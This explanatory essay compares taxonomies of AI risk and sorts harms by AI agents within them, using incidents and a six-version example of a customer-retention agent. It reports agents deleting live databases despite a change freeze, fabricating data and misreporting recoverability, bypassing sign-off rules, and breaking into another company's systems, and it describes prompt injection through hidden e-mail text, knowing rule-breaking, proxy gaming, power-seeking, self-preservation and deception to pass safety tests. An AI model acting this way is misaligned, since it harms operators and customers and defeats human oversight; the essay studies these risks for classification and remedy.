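# Taxonomies of AI risk sources and where harms done by AI agents fall in them

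## What these taxonomies sort, and what an AI agent harm is

A taxonomy of AI risks is a set of categories for the ways AI can lead to harm. Researchers, companies and governments have written many of them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 74 taxonomies and frameworks and extracted 1,725 risks from them. Three of the four best-known general schemes date from 2019, 2023 and 2025. The fourth sorts risks by who caused them, whether anyone intended them and when they arose.

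Much of this work is about AI in general, and 27 of the 74 documents never define the type of AI they discuss. AI agents are a narrower and newer subject. An agent is an AI system that is given a goal and tools and then chooses its own steps in acting on the world. Agents have already deleted companies' databases and taken down online services. Whether the general schemes have a sensible place for such harms depends partly on what one wants a scheme to do and partly on what it sorts, since schemes that seem to compete often sort different things.

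### Source, damage and severity

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a catalogue for people who draft technical standards. Using vocabulary from EU law and international standards, it defines a harm as damage or loss to people, property or the environment, a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk source as anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things. Sources therefore come before harms in the causal chain. A source can be a technical fault or something a person did or neglected to do.

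One incident shows how differently these taxonomies can classify the same harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent reportedly deleted his live database, fabricated data, and wrongly said that the original could not be restored.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, classifies the deletion by source. Its entry, *Incident 1152*, lists the deletion as caused by the AI, without intent, after deployment, through a "lack of capability or robustness". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its own monitor, which classifies the deletion by kind of damage. Its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists economic or property damage and reputational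 damage, with businesses as the affected party. Software produced both classifications, so neither is an expert verdict. Harms can also be sorted by severity, meaning how much damage was done. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes a scale for actual harm that runs from incident through serious incident to disaster, and a separate scale for harm that might have happened but did not.

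None of these answers determines the others. If a burglar had used an agent to wipe the same database, the loss would have been identical but the source entirely different. Almost nothing would have been lost if the Replit agent had ignored a freeze on an empty test database, though the source would have been the same.

In practice, causes and effects get mixed up. Slattery and colleagues have one taxonomy for origins and another for effects, but "lack of capability or robustness", the category the Replit deletion fell under, is a cause listed in the taxonomy of effects. Gipiškis and colleagues had already complained that the repository did not cleanly separate the two. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, built a tool that uses a language model to classify reported incidents, and found that the taxonomy of effects had no specific categories for physical harm, financial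 loss or damage to property. So he added a severity scale with ten kinds of harm. His spot-checks suggest that the tool's severity rating is one or two points away from a human's for roughly a fifth of incidents. He does not claim that a given score for financial loss is as bad as the same score for a breach of privacy, so the scale can be used to rank financial losses against each other but not against breaches of privacy.

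### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains that in an agent, the model also has a goal and tools such as a web browser, code execution or login credentials. The model picks a step, observes the result, and uses it to pick the next one.

The line between the two is a matter of degree. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by how involved the user was at the moment of failure. In 453 incidents, the user took part each time the system contributed. In the other 242, the agent led the work, and people only delegated, approved or looked on.

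Three of their cases show how greater autonomy changes who can notice a failure and whether anyone can still stop or undo it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a journalist for much of two hours, and he could have closed the window at any point. Lemkin learned of the deletion once it was complete. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost that service had never used Kiro. Wang and colleagues found each of their twelve types of failure at both low and high autonomy, so their evidence suggests that autonomy does not introduce a wholly new set of failures.

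The source of a harm is also harder to identify when an agent is involved. A chatbot's output usually does damage only after a person decides to act on it, and one can ask what that person intended. With an agent, the last human decision may have been a one-line instruction, and the harmful step may be one that nobody chose in advance. Loris Degioanni, technology chief of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in its instructions. If that is generally true, most agent harms trace back to whoever wrote the instructions, but if there are exceptions, a taxonomy also needs a category for the agent's own choices.

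For a definition of agent harm, *Owner-Harm* (2026) offers a useful start. Its subject is harm to the agent's owner, meaning whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and answers for what it does. A sequence of actions $\vec{a}$ harms an owner $O$ if and only if

$$U_O(s') < U_O(s_0) \;\wedge\; \exists\, a_i \in \vec{a} : \mathrm{cause}(a_i,\, s_0 \to s')$$

Here $s_0$ is the state of things before the agent acted, $s'$ is the state afterwards, and $U_O$ measures how good a state is for the owner. Under this formula, harm occurs when the owner ends up worse off and at least one of the agent's actions caused the change. Replacing $U_O$ with a measure of someone else's welfare makes the formula cover harm to them too. The formula leaves out harm from inaction. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, counts inaction that leads to missed opportunities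 as a kind of damage, alongside financial, physical and societal harm.

### The parties

The **developer** trains the model. The **operator** deploys the agent and gives it its task, tools and permissions. The **victim** is whoever suffers the harm. A **third party** is anyone else the agent's work involves or affects, and may be a victim, bystander or attacker.

Real incidents tend to involve more parties than this. In April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent destroyed the data of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage. Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor had built the coding agent around it. PocketOS was the operator because it was using the agent on its own systems. The deletion went through a fourth company, the infrastructure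 provider Railway, and the agent reportedly used an access token with a broad scope, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. PocketOS was also a victim, as were its customers, who lost reservations and records.

No party sees the whole of such an event. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company hosting the model sees the calls to it and the account behind them but not what the agent does in the outside world, while the victim sees only what the agent does. Someone sorting a harm by its source may therefore have only the company's evidence or only the victim's.

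### What a taxonomy is for

People build taxonomies for different purposes, one of which is to identify countermeasures. Gipiškis and colleagues attach remedies to their categories, such as acceptable-use rules and customer identity checks for intentional misuse, and human oversight for harm that the AI itself sets off. A category is useful for this purpose if the same remedy works for most of what is in it.

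Taxonomies are also used to count incidents. The tracker behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 reported incidents so that policymakers can see which kinds are growing. Such counts require different people to classify the same incident the same way. Two researchers on Wang and colleagues' study separately coded a fifth of its incidents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, depending on the type of failure. Even a reliable count includes only reported incidents, though, and reporting is voluntary.

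A taxonomy may also help to assign responsibility. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents by cause and records the entities responsible. Poor organizational decisions and breaches of the law caused many of them. But identifying the source of a harm doesn't establish who is responsible for it, and a company can be liable for harm it didn't want. Chocron and colleagues separate operators who want the harm from those who don't, but add that this distinction doesn't determine how severe the harm is or whether the operator is responsible for it.

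The last job is to check that nothing is missing. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue as a checklist for engineers, who check whether each risk source applies to their product. They thought completeness mattered more for this use than organization, and they saw "no obvious best way" to arrange the list.

A taxonomy's categories are **mutually exclusive** if no case belongs in more than one, and **exhaustive** if every case belongs in at least one. Slattery and colleagues observed that many AI risk taxonomies give up mutual exclusivity to be more exhaustive, while others stay compact and leave some risks out. Some taxonomies are designed to have both properties, such as the list of 66 types of harm in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026).

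Whether categories are worth making exclusive depends on how the taxonomy will be used. Wang and colleagues let an incident belong to as many of their twelve types as its sources support. The five types that concern the agent while it is still at work already total 692 entries for 695 incidents, so the counts for all twelve can't be read as shares of a whole. Overlap is more useful to a designer looking for controls, because an incident in which the user could neither see what the agent was doing nor stop it needs two fixes, and an exclusive scheme would record only one of the two problems. Similarly, recording only one responsible party per case hides any others who contributed.

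Any taxonomy can also be made exhaustive by adding an "other" category, which is fine for counting incidents but doesn't help someone looking for a remedy. A better test is whether the categories fit cases that weren't used to create them. Wang and colleagues sampled 280 incidents that their search had not selected, found 23 that belonged in the study, and could place all 23 without adding a new type. This is decent evidence that their types are exhaustive, though the 23 came from the same two databases as the other incidents in the study.

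### An agent that harasses customers

Chocron and colleagues, who have their own taxonomy for agents, give an example that adapts well to comparing taxonomies. A company tells a customer-retention agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that messages that make customers feel guilty work, and it escalates until it is harassing people.

Suppose the company sells subscriptions and runs the agent on a model from an outside developer. The agent can read customer records and incoming e-mail, and can send messages without approval. The company is the operator, and the victims are customers who never chose to deal with an agent. In the first four of the six versions below, the customers receive the same barrage of messages, so the damage and its severity stay fixed while the source varies. In the other two, each message is unobjectionable on its own.

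1. The operator orders the harassment. It instructs the agent to wear down anyone who tries to cancel, and the agent does as instructed.
2. The operator sets a target for cancellations and no limits on how to reach it. It wants loyal customers, and harassment never crosses its mind. The agent finds that guilt works and sends more and more of it.
3. The operator sets sensible limits, but an outsider sends the company an e-mail with a hidden text telling the agent to bombard customers. The agent treats the text as an instruction, which is what security researchers call a prompt injection.
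4. The operator has told the agent not to pester anyone. The agent registers, in the reasoning it writes out before acting, that its next message breaks this rule. It sends the message, and goes on sending them, because cancellations are falling.
5. The agent sends one polite, ordinary renewal reminder to a customer whose husband died the week before. The subscription was his. Nobody ever gave the agent that fact, and nothing in the records hints at it. The message causes real distress.
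6. Many companies run retention agents. Each agent sends a customer three messages a month, which most people would tolerate. Somebody with thirty subscriptions gets ninety, about three a day, and starts to miss messages from her doctor and her bank. If any one of the companies switched its agent off, she would hardly notice.

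## The 2019 division into accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI usually divided them into harm that somebody uses AI to bring about and harm from AI going wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal, and that analysts should also look at what they called structure. Later writers often cite the essay for a three-part division into accidents, misuse and structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't propose three separate categories, though, which matters when using the scheme to sort cases.

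### The last step in a causal chain

In the 2019 division, misuse means people using AI unethically, and the clearest cases involve malice. Examples include faked videos for political disruption and drones turned into flying bombs. Accidents are harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways, such as a crash in which a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings. Concern about misuse had led to discussion of reviewing AI research before publication, to keep powerful capabilities from reaching the wrong people. People worried about accidents worked on making systems interpretable, meaning that people have some insight into what the algorithm is doing, and robust, meaning that the system doesn't fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

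Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both approaches tend to stop at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. The chain of causes is often much longer, and there may be better places to intervene earlier in it.

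They then ask what would have to change for the risk to fall. On the misuse view, a malicious person would need different motives or incentives, or no access to the technology. On the accident view, an engineer would need to be more patient, competent or careful. In both cases, a change in one party's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. But they argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same after any one party changed its behaviour. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

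The slope stands for structure, their term for the environment and incentives under which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the railways' interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to a war that many think resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. As they acknowledge, historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how a technology could do harm without accident or misuse, but it isn't strong evidence that one did.

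### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

The essay divides the structural view into two questions. One is whether AI changes people's situations in ways that push even competent and well-meaning decision-makers towards risky choices. The main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI might improve data collection and processing so much that a state could track and destroy missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. Its rivals would then fear losing their ability to retaliate, and in a crisis even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They also mention monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy as harms that AI could cause by changing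 what is profitable.

The other question is whether existing incentives cause harms that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. The example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators initially blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

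The crash is a good example of a misleading last step, since better vision software would not have fixed the actual problem. It fits the avalanche argument less well, because the engineers alone could probably have prevented it by leaving the brake on. The structural claim holds up better for the risk of such crashes in general, because another team under the same pressure might have made the same trade-off. One party may therefore be able to prevent a particular harm but not the risk behind it, so anyone who uses the single-party test has to decide whether to apply it to the harm or to the risk.

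The accident view may not have to stop at the last step. Specialists in safety science, who study disasters in fields outside AI, look for hazards, meaning conditions that exist in a system before any loss and can lead to one. An investigator with that training would have asked about the disabled brake on the first day. The criticism therefore applies less to the study of accidents than to how people in AI had been talking about them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) collects organizational practices that research has linked to past disasters. It argues that risk depends on how a whole system is put together, and that AI research still pays too little attention to this. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further and argues that AI companies can drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety process they have set themselves.

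Governments can use regulation and liability law to address domestic incentives, but no authority can impose rules on countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought his country would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. Countries may build such weapons even if they all know the weapons are prone to accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that work on AI policy needs social scientists and historians as well as engineers, and that some risks call for collective norms and institutions because no company or country can remove them alone.

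### From a perspective to a third category

The essay recommends the structural "perspective" as a complement to the other two. That wording matters because structure can explain how an accident came about, as incentives did for the Uber crash. But many later writers made structure a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on EU law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and cites the 2019 essay for the last of them. *What we're missing the case for structural risks from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risks as lying beyond misuse and misalignment. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, combines the two approaches. He divides structural risk into three categories (structural causes, system causes and harmful feedback loops) but connects it to misuse and system failure, which he regards as the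 more immediate risks that structural forces influence.

Whittlestone and a co-author tried to undo the change in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They had noticed that people used "structural risk" for different things, and that they themselves were getting confused about where the category ended. For example, it was unclear whether a risk counts as structural when developers have an incentive to skimp on safety mechanisms and an accident follows. They argue that this doesn't need to be settled, because anyone can look at any risk structurally. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much the incentives contributed to a particular risk, or how much changing them would help. They keep two groups of cases, which match the two questions of the 2019 essay: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that don't look like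 AI risks but that AI helps to cause. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. For instance, researchers may release a language model because publishing is good for their reputations, and somebody else may then use it for mass disinformation.

In a later comment under the post, one of the two went further and said that most of this now seemed an unnecessary abstraction. According to the comment, things can go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of them. One could call a case misuse if it is mostly malintent, an accident if mostly incompetence and structural if mostly incentives, but nobody has defined "mostly".

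This is probably the most usable version of the scheme for thinking about a single incident, because it gives an investigator three things to look for without forcing a choice between them. It wouldn't work for counting incidents, where two people have to reach the same answer. It also has a gap when agents are involved, because malintent, incompetence and incentives are all facts about people. If an agent breaks a rule that it has registered, an investigator using the comment's list can record only that somebody built or supervised the agent badly.

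Treating structure as a separate category gives a definite answer more often, but it excludes cases that the 2019 essay was written to explain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risks as harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented. By that definition, the Uber crash is not structural.

### Harm that somebody should have foreseen

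Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the original pair on different grounds, arguing that foreseeable harm caused by negligence is neither an accident nor misuse. David Krueger, an AI researcher, is writing about existential risk (x-risk), which here mainly means human extinction. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without proper regard for the harm to everyone else, as he thinks happens by default with any unregulated technology of this sort. If a catastrophe followed, calling it an accident would make it sound unpredictable, when the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also rejects "misuse", because it suggests that they set out to do evil, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, he says, are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody for a large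 personal benefit.

Several people disagreed with him about the word "accident". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that when a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds to him much more like blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, since it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed to the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which assigned plenty of blame in its report. Shah agreed that outside the deployment of products, "accident" can suggest that nobody is at fault.

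Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and raised a different worry, that talk of accidents makes people think the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. This seems to be the part of his objection that holds up, because it doesn't depend on usage, unlike the question of whether "accident" excuses anyone, which both sides argued mostly from their own sense of the language. It is also close to what the 2019 essay had said about the last causal step. The worry doesn't favour any obvious replacement for "accident", however. When somebody suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger answered that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for others.

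Krueger also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He recommends Whittlestone and her co-author's post as a primer, but they say in it that such proportions make no sense. His claim is easier to defend if it means that incentives play a large part in most of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

A comment under Whittlestone and her co-author's post offers a finer scale, taken from law. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance one should have known about), to accident (a chance nobody could have been expected to know about). The 2019 accident class can include at least the last three. Grouping them together is fine if the purpose is to separate wanted from unwanted harm, but someone deciding who should pay for the damage would need the finer scale.

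### The classes of the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organizations, worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two match the 2019 categories of misuse and accidents fairly closely, while systemic risks resemble structure more loosely.

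Systemic risks are narrower than structural ones. The Report defines them as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the two it covers are effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. Both are effects of AI on structure, and the Report has no class for the effects of structure on AI. It discusses competition in the chapter on managing risks, where competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety, and again as a pressure on those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards such as limited permissions. The Report therefore treats the kind of incentive behind the Uber crash as a cause of risks in other classes, which is arguably closer to the 2019 essay than a separate third class would be.

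The Report discusses agents mainly under malfunctions. Its section on reliability warns that people have fewer chances to stop an agent's failures, and that errors can spread from one agent to another. A box in that section covers prompt injection, although prompt injection is a deliberate attack and the section is about unintended failures. The Report's discussion of malicious use also covers attacks on AI systems.

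The other place is the section on loss of control, which covers situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Loss of control is an outcome, whereas the Report otherwise sorts risks mostly by source. The usual concern is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. But the section also covers systems that someone has designed or instructed to undermine human control, possibly out of malice, which would count as misuse if sorted by source. Gradual loss of control through over-reliance on AI falls partly under human autonomy, among the systemic risks.

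The Report, which uses evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a less reassuring view in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published in September 2026. That summer, agents under evaluation at the AI developer OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The Panel defines loss of control more broadly than the Report does, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The two disagree less than they seem to, because an episode that people eventually stop can meet the Panel's definition but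 not the Report's.

### The six versions of the harassing agent

The customer-retention agent of the earlier example sorts as follows. The last column applies the single-party test to each harm.

| Version | 2019 class | Whose changed behaviour would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator orders harassment | Misuse | The operator's |
| 2. The operator sets a target and no limits | Accident | The operator's |
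| 3. An outsider hides an instruction in an e-mail | Misuse, through a system failure | The outsider's, or that of whoever could have made the agent resist |
| 4. The agent breaks a rule it has registered | Accident | The developer's, or the operator's through closer monitoring |
| 5. The agent sends a reminder to a bereaved customer | Accident, on a loose reading | The operator's, but only by sending no such reminders |
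| 6. Thirty companies send three messages each | Structure | No single party's |

Versions 1 and 6 are easy to classify. Version 6 is a small-scale example of AI's effect on structure. No company wants the customer to miss her doctor's messages, but cheap agents have made it worthwhile for everyone to write to her. If one company stops, she still gets 87 messages a month.

Version 3 is misuse if the last step is taken to be the last intentional act by a person, since an outsider misused somebody else's agent. But the agent then mistook an e-mail for an instruction, which its operator never intended, and if that counts as the last step, the harm is an accident. Insisting on one classification would be arbitrary, and both are worth recording for anyone choosing countermeasures.

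Versions 2, 4 and 5 all count as accidents in this division. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) already counted harm from specifying the wrong objective as an accident, and version 2's cancellation target without limits is a wrong objective. In version 4 the operator specified the right thing, and the agent knowingly disregarded it. In version 5 the agent did exactly what the company wanted, so "behaving in unintended ways" fits only if one stretches the phrase to cover unintended effects. On the legal scale, though, only version 5 is clearly an accident, since nobody could have known about the death. Version 2 looks more like negligence.

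The remedies have little in common. Limits on the number and tone of messages would have prevented version 2. In version 4 the agent overrode those limits, so the developer would have to train it differently, or someone would have to read its reasoning and stop it in time. Little could have prevented version 5, and the company can best prepare for such cases by making it easy to report a death and by apologizing quickly. The standard advice for accidents, to have more careful engineers and more robust systems, helps with only some of these problems. The broad class still works well for counting harms that nobody wanted, because a coder needs to establish only that no person intended the harm.

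*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents more narrowly. Developers must have had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices, and neither people nor AI can have realized what the consequences would be. Version 5 still counts as an accident, but version 4 falls under misalignment because the agent knew what the consequences would be. Version 2 is doubtful if operators are held to the same standard as developers, since setting a target with no limits is hardly reasonable practice. The narrower definition leaves no obvious place for it.

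The structural perspective is useful even for the versions that fall outside the structural category. In version 2, an investigator taking this perspective would ask why the company set a target without limits. Perhaps a manager's bonus depended on the cancellation figure, or competitors had already handed retention to agents and nobody wanted to wait for a review. A better instruction would fix this company's agent but leave those pressures in place for the next one. In version 4, the investigator would ask whether the developer released the model before testing how the agent treats rules that stand in the way of a target.

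The Hugging Face breach shows how much the merger matters in practice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two readings of the breach. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver one is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody chose, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. The breach is an accident in the 2019 scheme on either reading, but better security practices would not change how developers train agents.

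## The 2023 division into malicious use, racing, organizational failure and rogue AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, names four sources of catastrophe and matches each to a proximate cause, roughly the cause closest to the harm. This scheme puts the two explanations of the Hugging Face breach, careless security and aims that nobody chose, in different classes.

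| Source | Proximate cause | What it covers | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People use AI to do large-scale harm | Restricted access to dangerous models, customer screening, liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition drives people to deploy unsafe AI, though this is in no one's interest | Safety regulation, international agreements, public control of general-purpose AI |
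| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them | Safety culture, outside testing, internal audits, layered defences |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | People fail to control a technology more intelligent than they are | Research on honesty and transparency, limits on open-ended tasks, an international off-switch |

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) had already sorted dangerous AI systems by four causes: on purpose, by mistake, environment and independently. Suppose a system built to cure cancer starts trying to cause it because a sign was flipped in the function it maximizes. If a hacker flipped the sign, the system became dangerous on purpose. If a programmer flipped it by accident, the cause was a mistake, and if a cosmic ray hit the hardware, the cause was the environment. "Independently"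 covers systems that modify themselves. Slattery and colleagues also started from this taxonomy when they built their own scheme of causes, so two of the four general schemes build on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept Yampolskiy's four categories but changed what they cover. The environment became competition between companies and countries. Mistakes became the failings of organizations, whereas Yampolskiy had included a user who gives a badly thought-out command. The biggest change is that misaligned goals and drives such as self-preservation became internal causes, which gives agents a class of their own. Yampolskiy had put them under mistakes because he blamed them on poor design.

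### Malicious use and racing

According to the paper, when many people have access to a powerful technology, one malicious user is enough to cause a disaster. In one scenario, a biotechnology startup shares a model with approved researchers, and somebody leaks it within weeks. An extremist group that has spent years failing to make a deadly virus succeeds with the model's help, and millions die. People can also give an agent a malicious goal directly. A month after the release of the language model GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned it into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. The agent collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but couldn't plan far enough ahead to do any real damage.

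Racing can lead to an outcome that everyone involved would rather avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that military leaders see a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they build some weapon and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't, and so might well build it. In the accompanying story, several countries let AI systems retaliate without human approval because an enemy could strike before any person had time to respond. All of them would prefer less automation, but they don't trust each other to hold back. One system then strikes in response to a false alarm, the other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before anyone understands how it started.

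Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Under competition from imports, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode when another car hit it from behind. Competition might also affect which AI systems spread. An agent that only avoids getting caught has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it may be more profitable and more widely copied, even if nobody wanted a dishonest agent. Hendrycks and colleagues think failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

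### Accidents in organizations

The third source, organizational failure, covers disasters that can happen without malicious actors or competitive pressure. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when the space race with the Soviet Union had largely died down, and the Chernobyl reactor was a state project with no competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. At the Three Mile Island plant, for example, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators a valve was closed. AI systems are harder still to predict because even their developers don't understand their inner workings.

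If some accidents are inevitable, an organization should focus on keeping them from becoming catastrophes. Much of this depends on safety culture, which means that staff treat safety as one of the aims of their work rather than a constraint on it, and can report problems without fear of punishment. In a small accident at OpenAI, researchers tidying code reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model, and the model learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The coding mistake was ordinary, but the failure to stop the training until morning was an organizational problem.

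Layered defences are the other main remedy. In the Swiss cheese model of safety engineering, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and miss independently, then all three will miss $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or one in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same faulty log, they may miss the same actions, in which case one in ten still gets through. The layers should therefore have different weaknesses. Three copies of one filter protect much less than a filter, a spending limit and a person who checks.

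The paper's story for this source is more about whose advice a company follows than about engineering. A company hires a chief risk officer only because regulation requires it. The officer warns that a new model could help hackers, but the other executives point out that competitors do even less about safety, and the company releases it. A hacker nearly breaks into a bank. The company blocks only the technique the hacker used and trains a larger model. The officer resigns, and terrorists use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

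### How an AI system could go rogue

In this scheme, a rogue AI is a system that pursues goals against human interests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe four mechanisms. Proxy gaming and goal drift could give a system the wrong goal, power-seeking could make that goal dangerous, and deception could keep people from noticing in time.

**Proxy gaming** happens when a system finds a way to score well on a proxy without achieving the real goal. Developers use proxies, which are measurable and usually go along with the real goal, because what they really want is hard to measure. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than it could have by racing properly.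 A proxy usually works until a system optimizes it hard, and better systems can make the problem worse because they are better at finding loopholes.

**Goal drift** is a change in the system's goal itself. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that it happens through intrinsification, in which something useful as a means becomes an end. For example, people want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, if having more computing power regularly coincides with success, a system that learns from rewards might come to seek computing power even when it has no use for it. This requires a system that keeps adapting after its initial training, or a series of updated versions. The paper calls its discussion of goal drift its most speculative part, and the evidence is mainly an analogy with human learning.

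An AI agent can engage in **power-seeking** without valuing power for its own sake, because power is useful for many goals. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, since it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. Money, access and copies of itself could also help an agent achieve many goals. When OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, it rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden, yet they learned to build shelters out of the objects around them. This shows that an intermediate goal can emerge without a direct reward, though building a shelter in a game is very different from resisting human control. The paper's case for worry has three premises: people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, imperfectly controlled agents are easier to build and still attractive to use, and some of those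 agents will deliberately seek power over humans. Hendrycks and colleagues call the premises plausible but not certain. Unlike an oil spill, a power-seeking agent could resist the people trying to contain it.

**Deception** can emerge because training rewards what the evaluator sees. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged it through one camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. A more capable system could learn to pass safety tests in general. In the paper's story, a company retrains a system until it passes every test. The company believes the system now aims to be helpful, but the system has learned only to pass the tests and still has a goal of self-preservation from earlier training. It behaves well until shutting it down would be extremely costly, then stops cooperating and secures its own hardware.

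### What the split adds, tried on the six versions

The best argument for the scheme is that it separates accidents that the old classification grouped together but that need different remedies. If an agent does damage because nobody reviewed its permissions, a company can fix that with procedures that other industries have used for decades. If the agent pursues an aim that survived its safety training, the same procedures might limit the damage, but someone also has to work out how to train or inspect such systems, which is partly an unsolved research problem.

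The customer-retention agent shows how far this gets in practice.

| Version | Class in the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|
| 1. The operator orders harassment | Malicious use |
| 2. The operator sets a target and no limits | Organizational risk, or rogue AI through proxy gaming |
| 3. An outsider hides an instruction in an e-mail | Malicious use, with organizational risk for the weak defence |
| 4. The agent breaks a rule it has registered | Rogue AI |
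| 5. The agent sends a reminder to a bereaved customer | None, or organizational risk on a loose reading |
| 6. Thirty companies send three messages each | AI race, but only in the broad structural sense |

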